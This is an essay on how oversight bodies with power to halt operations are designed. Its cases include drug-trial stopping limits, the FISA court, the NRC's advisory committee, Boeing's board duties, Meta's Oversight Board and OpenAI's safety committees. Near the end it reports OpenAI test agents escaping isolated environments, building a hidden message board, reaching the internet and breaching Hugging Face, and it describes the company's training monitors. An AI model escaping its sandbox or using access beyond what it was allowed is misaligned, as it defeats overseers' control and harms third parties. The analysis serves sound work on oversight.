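If the drug has no effect on deaths, a single look at the data will find z outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 about 5% of the time, which is the usual two-sided error rate. A committee that looked five times and stopped whenever z fell outside that range would have about a 14% chance of a false alarm.

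The statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed limits that start very high and fall with each look, keeping the overall error rate at 5%. With five equally spaced looks, the limit at look *k* is 2.04 × √(5/k).

| Look | Deaths so far | Limit on z | Smallest imbalance that crosses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4.56 | 73 against 27 |
| 2 | 200 | 3.23 | 123 against 77 |
| 3 | 300 | 2.63 | 173 against 127 |
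| 4 | 400 | 2.28 | 223 against 177 |
| 5 | 500 | 2.04 | 273 against 227 |

The gap is 46 deaths at every look. That is overwhelming among 100 deaths but fairly modest among 500, which is why the early limits look so strict. Strict early limits also leave the last one close to the usual 1.96, so the sponsor gives up little by allowing the extra looks.

Waiting for stronger evidence can lead to more deaths. Suppose the first look shows 62 deaths on the drug and 38 on the placebo, so that z is 2.4. This would be significant in a single test, but under the rule the trial continues. If the imbalance is a fluke, it will probably shrink. If the drug really is that harmful, the second look might show 124 deaths against 76, with z at 3.39, and the committee would recommend stopping. By then, the drug group would have had another 24 excess deaths.

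For this reason, many trials set looser limits for harm than for benefit. The limits are also only guides, so a committee can recommend stopping over an unexpected side effect, or continuing when one outcome looks bad but others look good.

Most other bodies have too little data for a rule like this. NASA, for example, could not reasonably have waited to lose a third shuttle before acting. But they can still agree on a limit beforehand, which makes it harder to explain away a bad result once money and reputations are at stake.

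### The hormone trial of 2002

The Women's Health Initiative, a large American research programme, tested whether hormone pills prevented heart disease in women after menopause. One of its trials gave 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 either oestrogen combined with progestin or a placebo. The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a government agency, sponsored the trial and planned to follow the women for an average of eight and a half years.

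The monitoring board had limits for several outcomes, including breast cancer, and a combined index of serious events to weigh harms against benefits. In 2000 and 2001 it had participants told that heart attacks, strokes and blood clots were more common among women on hormones. The trial continued because it was still unclear whether the benefits outweighed the harms. Telling people about a risk and letting them decide whether to stay is a useful step short of stopping, but it is an option only when the people at risk can leave.

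On 31 May 2002 the board found that the statistic for breast cancer had reached 3.19, past its limit of 2.32, and that the combined index also pointed towards harm. It recommended stopping, and the institute agreed. In July the women were told to stop taking the pills, about three years early.

The added risk to any one woman was small. For every 10,000 women taking the hormones for a year, there were about eight more cases of invasive breast cancer, seven more heart disease events, eight more strokes and eight more clots in the lungs. There were also six fewer colorectal cancers and five fewer hip fractures. Without a limit set in advance, the board might well have argued about those figures for another year.

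In a companion trial of oestrogen alone, the sponsor made the final decision. The monitoring board was divided in early 2004 and the results had not crossed any limit, but the National Institutes of Health, the institute's parent agency, stopped the trial. The sponsor was more cautious than the board in this case, which is the opposite of what people tend to imagine.

Doctors still disagree about how far the 2002 result applies to women who start hormones in their early fifties, since the participants' average age was 63. The board only had to decide whether the trial should continue, which is a narrower question than who should take the drug.

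### Does a body that nearly always approves do anything?

A body with the power to stop an operation may rarely use it. Critics have long called the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court a rubber stamp. Its federal judges meet in secret to rule on government requests to watch suspected spies and terrorists, and they normally hear only the government's side.

The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) reported to Congress that the government filed 254 final applications in 2025 for electronic surveillance, physical searches or both. The court approved electronic surveillance in all 250 applications that requested it and changed the proposed orders in only eight.

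The federal courts' administrators have to publish the numbers of orders granted, modified and denied under a 2015 law, as the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities* explains. They count proposed applications, which the government must normally submit at least seven days before it wants a ruling. Their figures for 2025 look very different:

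| Result | Proposed applications | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Granted | 157 | 61% |
| Modified | 82 | 32% |
| Denied in part | 15 | 6% |
| Denied in full | 3 | 1% |

The difference arises during that week, when the court raises questions and the government rewrites the application, or withdraws it after learning that the judges would refuse it. Most of the weak parts are gone by the time the government files a final version. The U.S. Department of Justice calls this a "robust interaction", though it has an obvious interest in describing it that way. Still, 39% of proposals did not get through as first submitted, so the court does not appear to be a rubber stamp.

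The figures don't show how much the changes mattered, because halving the length of a wiretap and correcting a minor clause both count as modifications. The figures also leave out requests that officials never drafted because they expected a refusal. Deterring those requests may be the court's largest effect.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's greater weakness is that its judges can assess only the facts they receive. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in the four applications the court had approved to watch Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser. Someone with access to the FBI's files and a reason to argue the other side might have solved that problem, though more refusals would not have.

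A low refusal rate is weak evidence that a body approves proposals without real scrutiny, because it may change them instead of refusing them, as the Twenty Committee's heavy editing of messages also suggests. A better test is to keep the first version of each proposal and have outsiders compare it with the approved version. If the changes rarely affected the risk, the body probably did approve the proposals without real scrutiny. The outsiders should also check a few approved cases against the original evidence.

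### Many may stop, only the body may restart

Even a body that meets every day cannot stop something that will go wrong in ten minutes, so it is practical to let many people stop an operation but only the body restart it. Control-room operators at American nuclear plants can shut down a reactor on their own judgement. In a drug trial, a doctor can take a patient off the drug, and the sponsor can suspend the whole trial without waiting for its monitoring committee. If the FDA halts a trial, the sponsor cannot resume it until the agency gives permission.

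Stopping and restarting an operation need different rules because the usual mistakes have different consequences. An unnecessary stop wastes hours or days, while failing to stop may cause permanent harm. Restarting is seldom as urgent, and the person most eager to restart is often the one who is behind schedule.

False alarms are the main objection. If 40 people hold the power and each makes one mistaken stop every ten years, the organisation will have four needless stops a year. At half a day each, it loses two days a year. That is a minor loss for a laboratory but might not be for a hospital's only operating theatre, where fewer people should hold the power.

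The person who stops an operation should not have to prove that it was dangerous. The body should meet within a day, hear from that person directly, and either restart the work or explain what has to change. It should also protect anyone who stops work in good faith. A formal power to stop would have been little use to Rodney Rocha, the NASA engineer with the unsent email, if the last person to use it had lost a promotion.

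Some operations are dangerous to interrupt. Nobody could stop the space shuttle Columbia once it was in orbit, and patients can become ill if they stop certain drugs suddenly. The charter should describe the safe condition for each kind of operation and say who must bring it about. If the body cannot assemble a quorum after a stop, the operation should stay in that condition while the question goes to the senior council. Otherwise a few vacancies could turn a one-day pause into an indefinite ban and give the council a good reason to abolish the body.

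### Protection from abolition

People who lose time or money because of a committee have a reason to want it weakened, even if it can only advise. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards reviews the safety of proposed American reactors for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses them. The committee has legal protection because the regulator once went against its advice.

In 1956 a group of utilities applied to build a sodium-cooled reactor in Michigan. The committee reported internally that it had too little information to establish whether the reactor could operate safely. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, issued a conditional construction permit anyway. This led Congress to write the committee into law in 1957, according to *Improving the Efficiency of NRC Power Reactor Licensing* (Bowen, Ponangi and Meserve, 2026). The law required the committee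 to review every application for a commercial reactor and made its reports public, except for classified material.

If the committee recommends changes, the NRC's staff publish a response saying what they will change or why they won't. The commissioners settle any disagreement. The committee's advice has been enough to bring about changes. In 1959 the committee said it could not consider a novel reactor at Piqua, Ohio, to be "without undue public hazard" unless it had a more substantial containment system, and the applicant agreed to add one. In 1966 it warned that emergency planning had received too little attention, and minimum requirements for emergency plans eventually followed.

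In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to cut the committee's staff and functions to the minimum the law required. By January 2026, according to the NRC's *ACRS Full Committee and Subcommittee Structure* (2026), the committee was focusing on "unique, novel and noteworthy" issues. It examined operating reactors only when the commissioners referred a question to it, and they had referred two.

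On 17 November 2026 the NRC published a rule that would formalise many of the cuts. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that the committee has had nine members over the past year, although the law allows 15. The rule would set a minimum of seven. It would also end the automatic referral of licence renewals, the committee's regular reviews of safety research, and its right to propose new regulations and get an answer within 90 days. The changes take effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections by 17 December 2026.

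The committee's reviews would also exclude emergency planning outside a plant's boundaries, which the NRC considers tangential to the plant's safety. The committee's 1966 warning might therefore fall outside its remit today.

The case for cutting back the committee's reviews is partly reasonable. *Support the Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act*, from Rep. Harshbarger's office, points out that the regulator had little expertise of its own in 1957 and has plenty now, so scrutinizing every application equally could delay the novel designs that most need scrutiny. The committee's own chairman, Greg Halnon, endorsed the rule in Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). But Bowen and colleagues, one of whom used to chair the NRC, found that the committee's past reviews accounted for only about 3 to 11% of the time needed to license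 a new reactor. The NRC expects the rule to save less than $400,000 a year.

Congress may go further. The July 2026 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act* (2026) would let the committee propose a review of an application but begin one only if the commissioners specifically asked. Keith (2026) reported in *House Passes Four Nuclear Bills, Advances Fuel Measures* that the House had passed the bill in November. The Senate has yet to act. Bowen and colleagues would also drop unnecessary reviews, such as those of designs the NRC has already approved, but let the committee choose which ones. Their version would save much of the same time without letting the commissioners keep an awkward case from their advisers.

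The 1957 law has protected the two things it spelled out, the committee's existence and its review of new reactors. Functions that rested on regulations or the commissioners' goodwill were much easier to remove. A new body's charter should therefore list the cases it must see, its minimum membership, its right to a written answer and its power to open a question itself. Only the senior council, or an authority above it, should be able to change those clauses. An organisation can revise a promise it made to itself, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause development.

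Abolition should remain possible, because some bodies should be abolished, such as Nixon's intelligence committee, which met twice. Making the process slow and visible is enough, perhaps by requiring 90 days' notice, written reasons and a chance for the body to reply. Members should stay in office until their successors arrive, because empty seats can disable a body without anyone announcing its abolition.

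## Placing the body inside a company

A charter protects a body only if someone with power over the company is willing to enforce it, and who that is depends on where the company places the body. The body can be a committee of the board or of management. The company can also bind itself, by contract or through a trust, to an outside body whose members have no other role in the company.

### Three places for one decision

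Suppose a company plans to release an AI model on Friday, and on Wednesday a tester finds that the model can help people break into hospital computers.

A management committee could meet that afternoon. Its members know the model, can question the tester themselves and can put engineers to work on a fix. But they answer to the chief executive, who may have promised the model to customers and can usually overrule the committee. TechTarget's *Does your organization need an AI ethics committee?* reports that the committee at BlackLine, which makes accounting software, can delay or halt a use of AI, while others can only advise.

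A board committee has more authority over the chief executive, because the board can hire and fire the chief executive. Its members could meet by Thursday, but they would have to learn about the problem quickly, mostly from the executives who want to release the model. Most directors are part-time, and the studies of busy directors suggest that other work makes them weaker monitors. They also have to look after the company's interests, which may differ from the hospitals'.

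Members of an outside body can refuse most freely because no bonus or promotion of theirs depends on the release. They also know least about the model, and might need weeks to understand the problem even if the company gave them full access. They have only the powers that the contract gives them. An outside body can also have a role other than ruling on cases. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, for example, appoints directors.

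| Place | Knowledge | Usual speed | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management committee | First-hand | Hours | Low, since members answer to the chief executive |
| Board committee | Mostly from managers' reports | Weeks, or a day in an emergency | From the chief executive, but not from the company's interests |
| Outside body | Whatever the company agrees to show it | Weeks or months | High, as long as its funding is secure |

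### The duty of oversight in Delaware

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its courts strongly influence what boards do about safety. A 1996 case about Caremark, a health-care company, established that directors must make a good-faith effort to oversee the business. They can breach this duty by setting up no reporting system, or by setting one up and then consciously ignoring it. Directors who try to oversee the company but do it badly are not liable under Caremark.

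Shareholders bring these suits on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company. The shareholders usually have to show first that the board could not decide impartially whether to sue, for example because too many directors would be defendants. Most Caremark suits fail at this stage.

One that survived concerned Blue Bell Creameries, which made little except ice cream. In 2015 its products spread the bacterium listeria, and three people died. The company recalled all its products and laid off more than a third of its workforce. Managers had received five positive listeria tests in 2013 and ten in 2014, but the board's minutes showed no discussion of them. In September 2014 an executive told the directors that an outside sanitation audit had gone well. The board met on 19 February 2015 without discussing listeria, and the first recall came four days later.

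A lower court dismissed the suit. It reasoned that Blue Bell had safety manuals and outside testing, so the shareholder was really complaining that the controls had worked badly. Strine (2019), in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, reversed that decision on behalf of a unanimous Delaware Supreme Court. The manuals and tests were evidence of what managers did, but the duty belongs to the board. On the facts alleged, the board had:

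- no committee that dealt with food safety
- no rule requiring managers to report to it on food safety
- no schedule for discussing food safety, such as once a quarter

The directors replied that managers regularly discussed operations with them. Strine answered that managers probably do this at every company's board meetings, so the duty would mean nothing if that were enough to meet it.

The Supreme Court let the suit go ahead without deciding whether the directors were at fault. Even so, the ruling gives boards a strong reason to form a safety committee. Strine noted that shareholders usually lose these cases because they have to concede that the company had a relevant committee, regular reports or outside auditors. The court said it was not judging how well such a system worked, so a board can get much of the legal protection from a committee that does little.

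Boeing's directors faced a similar suit after two 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The Delaware Court of Chancery let the claim against them proceed in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021). On the facts alleged, no board committee was directly responsible for airplane safety, the board did not discuss safety regularly, and managers had no standing duty to report on it. Boeing pointed to its audit committee, which oversaw risk, but that committee had concentrated on financial risks. The directors' first call about the 2018 crash came almost a month later and was optional. The court also accepted that this crash could count as a warning the directors knowingly ignored.

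### Boeing's committee and the door plug

Boeing's board created an Aerospace Safety Committee in August 2019, five months after the second crash. A settlement of the shareholders' suit later strengthened the committee. *The Boeing Company Shareholder Derivative Litigation*, by Lieff Cabraser, a law firm that represented the shareholders, lists the terms. At least three directors had to have experience in aviation, engineering or product safety, and the company's chief safety and compliance officers had to report to the committee. Boeing also agreed to keep the jobs of chair and chief executive separate, and to appoint an ombudsperson for five years to hear employees' safety concerns. However, the ombudsperson reported to an executive, the chief safety officer.

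Insurers paid the company the settlement's $237.5 million. If insurers usually pay, Caremark probably influences directors more through embarrassment and years of litigation than through the fear of losing their own money.

The committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024, or about every six weeks. All its members were independent directors with relevant experience, and the full board discussed airplane safety at every meeting. On paper, Boeing had filled the gaps that the 2021 ruling described.

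On 5 January 2024 a door plug, the panel that fills an unused exit, blew off a nearly new 737 MAX at about 15,000 feet. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board investigated and described what went wrong in *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025). In September 2023 workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, opened the plug to repair rivets and did not fill in the required paperwork. No door plug specialists were working when it was closed the next day, and nobody put back the four bolts that held it. Nobody inspected the job because there was no record of it.

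The investigators blamed Boeing for failing to adequately train, guide and oversee its factory workers. They also found that its safety management system, the process for spotting and reducing risks, had been inadequate for the two years before the accident. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aircraft makers, had not made sure that Boeing fixed "repetitive and systemic" problems with how it removed parts.

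A board committee can find out whether a factory's inspections work, even though it cannot check every bolt. Boeing's directors received many reports, in which the most relevant facts were easy to miss. *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026), the ruling on a second shareholder suit, describes compliance reports from 2022 and 2023 that mentioned formal notices from the FAA to Boeing. Some of the notices concerned Boeing's rules on removing parts, but the shareholders could not show that the directors knew what the notices were about.

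Directors heard more about "stamping", with which workers certify that they have finished a step. Reports in 2022 called false or mistaken stamps a moderate risk and described plans to deal with it. The 2023 report said the problem had stayed about the same since 2021 and the company's efforts had not yet meaningfully reduced it. Reports that pair each problem with a plan can reassure directors for years. Boeing could instead have set a limit in advance, as drug trials do. For example, it could have decided not to increase monthly aircraft production until the number of bad stamps had fallen by a third.

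Such a rule would have needed someone with the power to hold back production. None of the settlement terms that Zurn and Lieff Cabraser describe gave the safety committee that power. After the accident, the FAA froze Boeing's plans to expand, capping production at 38 of the aircraft a month.

The committee reacted quickly, meeting within a day of the accident and twice more within a week. It may also have prevented other accidents. But Boeing still delivered an aircraft without the bolts, even though the committee had expert members, regular meetings and plenty of reports.

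### What the second ruling means for AI companies

The shareholders who sued over the door plug filled 95 pages with safety reports the directors had received, and argued that nearly all were warnings the board had ignored. Zurn, who had also decided the 2021 case, dismissed the suit on 13 August 2026. She held that most of the reports were about general risks managers were already working on, and that some had nothing to do with the accident. *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes this as a narrower view of the duty than in other recent cases.

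The result is sensible as a rule about personal liability, because directors would have a reason to ask for fewer reports if every report could later become evidence against them. But it makes winning in court poor evidence that a safety committee works, since the judge decides whether the directors acted in bad faith, not whether better oversight would have prevented the accident.

Zurn also distinguished breaking the law from taking a business risk, such as relying on inexperienced workers. Courts give directors much more freedom over business risks. An AI company's most dangerous decisions may fall into this category wherever no law sets a safety standard for them, so Caremark would put little pressure on its board. According to commentary on Mondaq, AI regulation is also too patchy to give directors a baseline they could meet and feel safe. The commentary suggests that boards consider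 adding AI to the charter of an existing audit, risk or governance committee.

Many boards seem to be assigning AI oversight to a committee. According to an Ernst & Young analysis cited by TechTarget, the number of S&P 500 companies with a designated committee overseeing AI more than tripled in 2025. But a board can assign this responsibility by adding a line to a committee's charter, without adding any meeting time. The count also includes companies that only use AI, for which an existing committee may well be enough. A company that builds dangerous models has to make many more decisions, and harder ones.

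### Meta's Oversight Board

The best-known outside body in the technology industry is the Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta, which owns all three, announced the board in 2018, when the company was in trouble over the misuse of users' data and false information around elections. The first 20 members joined in 2020. Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work* describes the members as prominent academics, media veterans and civil society figures.

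People who disagree with Meta's decision to remove a post or leave it up can appeal to the Oversight Board, which selects a small number of cases. Meta also refers cases to it. The board's ruling on the post is binding. The board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* describes a case in which Meta had left up a deepfake video of a British local politician. The board overturned that decision because the video contained hate speech against refugees. The board can also recommend changes to Meta's policies. Meta has to respond publicly but does not have to adopt them.

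By July 2026 the board had issued more than 200 decisions, or roughly three a month. That is a tiny fraction of the posts that Meta rules on, so most of the board's influence has to come from its recommendations. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 317 recommendations since 2021 and gives a success rate of 74%. The 74% includes recommendations that Meta was still working on and others that Meta said it was already following. Social Media Today's *Meta reaffirms funding for Oversight Board* later reported that Meta had "implemented" 75%, a stronger claim than the board's own.

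Meta publishes its own account twice a year. Turner (2026), in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, reports that Meta had answered 326 recommendations. In an appendix, Meta sorts 89 of them by status: 21 complete, 49 in progress, 17 long-term and two with no further updates. The appendix seems to leave out most of the older, finished ones, so it understates Meta's overall record. Still, it suggests that much of the work counted as success is unfinished.

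The board also has no control over Meta's largest policy choices. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender identity. The board criticised Meta that April for acting "hastily", but it could not reverse the changes.

Its other weakness is that it depends on Meta for money. Meta pays for the board through a trust so that it doesn't pay members directly. In 2024 Meta promised at least $30 million a year for three years. In spring 2026 Platformer reported that Meta was considering ending its support. That May the board announced another $13 million from Meta to keep it running through 2028, according to CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028*. Quartz (2026), citing Engadget, reported that Meta had not yet transferred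 all the money for 2028 and that talks about the board's future were unresolved.

A trust protects the money already in it but cannot make the company add more. One remedy is for the company to pay each January for the year starting two years later. If it ever stopped paying, the body would still have two years of funding to finish its cases and tell the public what had happened.

### What two of its members advise

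In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (July 2026), board members Yoshino and Lemos recommend independent bodies that rule on specific decisions by AI companies and publish their reasons. Each body would have irrevocable funding and members from around the world, who would serve fixed, staggered terms that the company could not cut short without cause. The company would have to obey the body's binding decisions and respond publicly to its non-binding ones. The body would judge the company against standards that the company could not change for its own convenience, such as international human rights law or a published constitution.

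Most of this advice would suit any outside body, and the Oversight Board members wrote from experience, since their funding had been in doubt a few months earlier. They also have a stake in the idea, because the Board has sought work with AI companies. That work would require changes to the Board's legal documents, and Quartz reported that Meta had not moved forward with those changes.

Ruling on posts is also quite different from ruling on AI models. The board usually takes up a post after Meta has decided what to do with it. Meta can restore or remove the post later, but a company cannot recall a model once it has published the weights. An outsider can usually read the evidence about a post in a few minutes, while specialists may need weeks to assess the evidence about a model. Some of that evidence, such as how a model helps with a biological weapon, would be dangerous to publish. An outside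 body for AI would therefore need technical staff, access to models before release and permission to keep part of its reasoning secret. Yoshino and Lemos acknowledge that the technical questions differ, but argue that the problem of restraining a powerful company is much the same.

### Two bodies that broke down

Google announced an eight-member outside advisory council on AI in late March 2019 and dissolved it less than two weeks later, before it had met. In that time, thousands of employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigration, and another member withdrew. Google had picked the members itself and given them no power to decide anything, so it had little reason to keep the council once the choice of members became controversial.

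Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had an AI ethics board that worked for several years. In 2019 the company followed the board's advice not to put face recognition on body cameras. In spring 2022 the board voted against even a small police trial of drones armed with Tasers. Then a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, and within days Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company would develop such drones to stop school shootings. Nine members of the board resigned in protest, and Axon paused the project.

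The resignations halted the plan after the board's vote had failed to, but members can resign only once, and Axon lost most of its advisers. The board had no power to delay the announcement. Even a right to 30 days' notice before Axon announced any plan the board had voted against would have given both sides time to argue in private, once the first shock of the shooting had passed.

### Combining the three

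A company can use more than one of these places. For an AI developer, a management committee could rule on ordinary cases, because it has the knowledge and can meet the same day. A board committee could have the power to stop a release, and could hear any case that a management committee member refers to it in writing. An outside body could review a sample of decisions each year, including some approvals, with access to the original test results.

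The board committee would need its own source of information, or it would depend on managers for it, as Boeing's did. In many companies, the head of internal audit reports to both the board's audit committee and the chief executive. The head of the safety body's secretariat could similarly report to both the board committee and the chief executive, and the chief executive should need the committee's consent to dismiss that person.

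To keep each layer from relying on the others' checks, the charter should name one body to approve each kind of operation, and each approval should list the people who read the evidence.

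## OpenAI's safety committees and what they have decided

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a management committee that recommends safety measures and a board committee that can halt a release. Executives rank between the two and can reject the management committee's advice. In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems, OpenAI paused training twice, and it decided not to release a new model. It usually attributes such decisions to "we" without saying which body made them.

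### From the Safety Advisory Group to the board

OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers three kinds of ability that could lead to severe harm: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI research that speeds up the development of AI itself. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

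Each kind of ability has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In 2025 the company had not yet worked out the safeguards for Critical models, so it committed to halting further development of any model that reached that threshold until it had.

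A decision under the framework goes through four steps:

1. Staff test the model to see which thresholds it may have reached.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, recommends what safeguards the model needs.
3. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation.
4. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the leadership's decisions.

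The Safety Advisory Group can therefore only advise on safeguards, although it has the final say on some technical matters, such as the threat models that describe how a disaster might happen. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which compares developers' safety practices, recommends that OpenAI stop letting its leaders override the group.

Leaders who can overrule the advisory group will consider the downsides of delay, but they also gain the most from a release. Their override is less dangerous if the board committee is alert, because the committee can halt a release the leaders have approved. It can do so only if it knows about the disagreement, so the advisory group should send it every recommendation the leaders reject, in the group's own words, on the day they reject it.

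In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet new laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) said the older framework was still the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. Critics call the newer document a watered-down version. They point out that it omits the advisory group's responsibility for judging whether a model has crossed a threshold, and that it applies largely to models the company has released.

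### How the Safety and Security Committee changed

The board committee has had three forms in two and a half years.

| From | Members | Power |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Four directors, including the chief executive, and five senior staff | Recommends measures to the full board |
| September 2024 | Four directors from outside management | Can delay a release, along with the full board |
| October 2025 | Directors of the nonprofit that controls the company | Can require safety measures, including halting a release |

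When OpenAI (2024) announced the committee, Bret Taylor chaired both it and the board. The other members included chief executive Sam Altman, the chief scientist, and the heads of preparedness, safety systems, alignment science and security. These employees knew the work first-hand, but the committee's first task was to spend 90 days evaluating the company's safety processes, which they ran themselves.

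That review led to a more independent committee, which OpenAI described in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). Altman and the staff members left the committee, and Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were Quora chief executive Adam D'Angelo, retired general Paul Nakasone, and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. The company's leaders would brief the committee on safety tests before major releases, and its members would have regular contact with the safety and security teams.

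The third version came out of OpenAI's restructuring. The nonprofit that had always controlled the business became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose). The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed this in exchange for 20 concessions, which Not For Private Gain (2026) goes through clause by clause. The site carries the work of two advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode. Several of the concessions concern safety decisions:

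- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of making sure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not the stockholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit's board and has a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security.
- The committee's chair sits only on the nonprofit's board, but can observe the company's board meetings.
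- The company gives the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, at no cost.
- Within a year, at least one more director must sit only on the nonprofit's board.
- The company publishes a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.

These terms protect the committee better than an ordinary board resolution would, because OpenAI would have to break or renegotiate an agreement with two states to dissolve it. In November 2025, Not For Private Gain called the outcome a substantial improvement on OpenAI's original proposal, though it still considered the restructuring contrary to the nonprofit's purpose.

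OpenAI has not published the contract itself, or the board resolution that defines the committee's authority, so outsiders don't know what counts as a safety and security matter. They also don't know whether a release goes ahead or waits if the committee has not ruled in time, so they can't place the committee exactly on the ladder of authority.

### Two formal requests for delay

The best evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's testimony in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Kolter said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay", and that on many other occasions its questions or requests for more data before the final review had held up a model. He reported no pushback from the company.

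The committee's questions may have mattered as much as its formal requests, as they do at the American surveillance court, where the government rewrites many applications before the judges rule. But Kolter gave too little detail for an outsider to judge the effect. It is not known which models were delayed, why, or for how long, or whether the delays made any of them safer.

The lack of pushback could mean that OpenAI's leaders fully accept the committee's authority, or that the delays were too short to matter much. Kolter also spoke of requests, and everyone's acceptance of a request doesn't show what would happen if the committee ordered a long halt against the chief executive's wishes.

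### Who knew about the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of the isolated computers where the company was testing their hacking skills and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Readers can use OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the critics' report to trace who knew what beforehand.

| Date in 2026 | Who knew what |
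|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet, which the agent was not supposed to do |
| 27 June | Responders linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test, but advised that there was no need to stop it |
| 5 July | The leaders handling a server failure did not know about the message board or understand its significance |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an attack |
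| 20 July | OpenAI connected the attack to its own models, after a security alert the day before |
| 21 July | OpenAI notified Hugging Face and told the public |

The server failed because the agents used it so heavily. The security team repaired it, accidentally wiping the message board, and the company restarted the tests. Within days the agents had built a new message board and regained access to the internet. If the leaders had known what their colleagues saw in May, they would have had a much better reason to keep the tests off.

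OpenAI has said the Safety and Security Committee would oversee the investigation. It has not said when the committee first heard about the message board, the June decision or the server failure. Members could have demanded in time that the tests stop only if they knew before the attack, and knowing in June would have given them about two weeks. Waiting for a release review would not have helped, because OpenAI never meant to release the research models that were mainly responsible.

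Incidents therefore need their own route to the committee. OpenAI could require staff to report any escape from an isolated environment to the committee within a day, even if it looks minor and somebody has already fixed it. Most reports would be dull, but a member who read one about the message board in May and another about the server in July might have asked whether they were connected.

### The August pause

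Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped its research models from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then gradually restored these abilities under stricter controls. Within weeks, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. It reached this conclusion on the night of 6 August and disclosed it the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quoted a White House official as saying that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay to Astra's release.

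On 18 August OpenAI also announced, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In this form of training, a model earns rewards for good results. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), this was the first time the company had paused parts of its development over safety. It restarted the large run on 28 August.

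OpenAI did not say in its August announcements who ordered the pause. The Safety Advisory Group would normally assess whether Astra was Critical, and the Safety and Security Committee would oversee the leaders' response, so both may well have been involved. Research managers could also have stopped the work themselves and told the committees afterwards, which would be a sensible way to deal with an emergency.

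Whether the pause went far enough is disputed. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards. Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI labelled Astra Critical without first updating the framework, and so improvised its safeguards when it needed them. OpenAI let some Astra training continue in August where it met the new, stricter security requirements. It also acknowledged that it needed a broader approach and promised to revise the framework.

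The new requirements arguably satisfied the rule's purpose, since it matters that the safeguards exist, not which document contains them. But a company that writes the standard just before deciding whether to approve a valuable model will be tempted to write one that the model can meet. The Safety and Security Committee would be the obvious body to approve such a standard, but OpenAI has not said whether the committee did so.

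### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI's August announcement included a rule for decisions that are too urgent for either committee. Automated detectors monitor a model's internal activity during training and tests, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful systems that examine the model's actions and reasoning. If those systems find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. The teams must pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

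This is a good default rule because any doubt leads to a stop, but OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covered.

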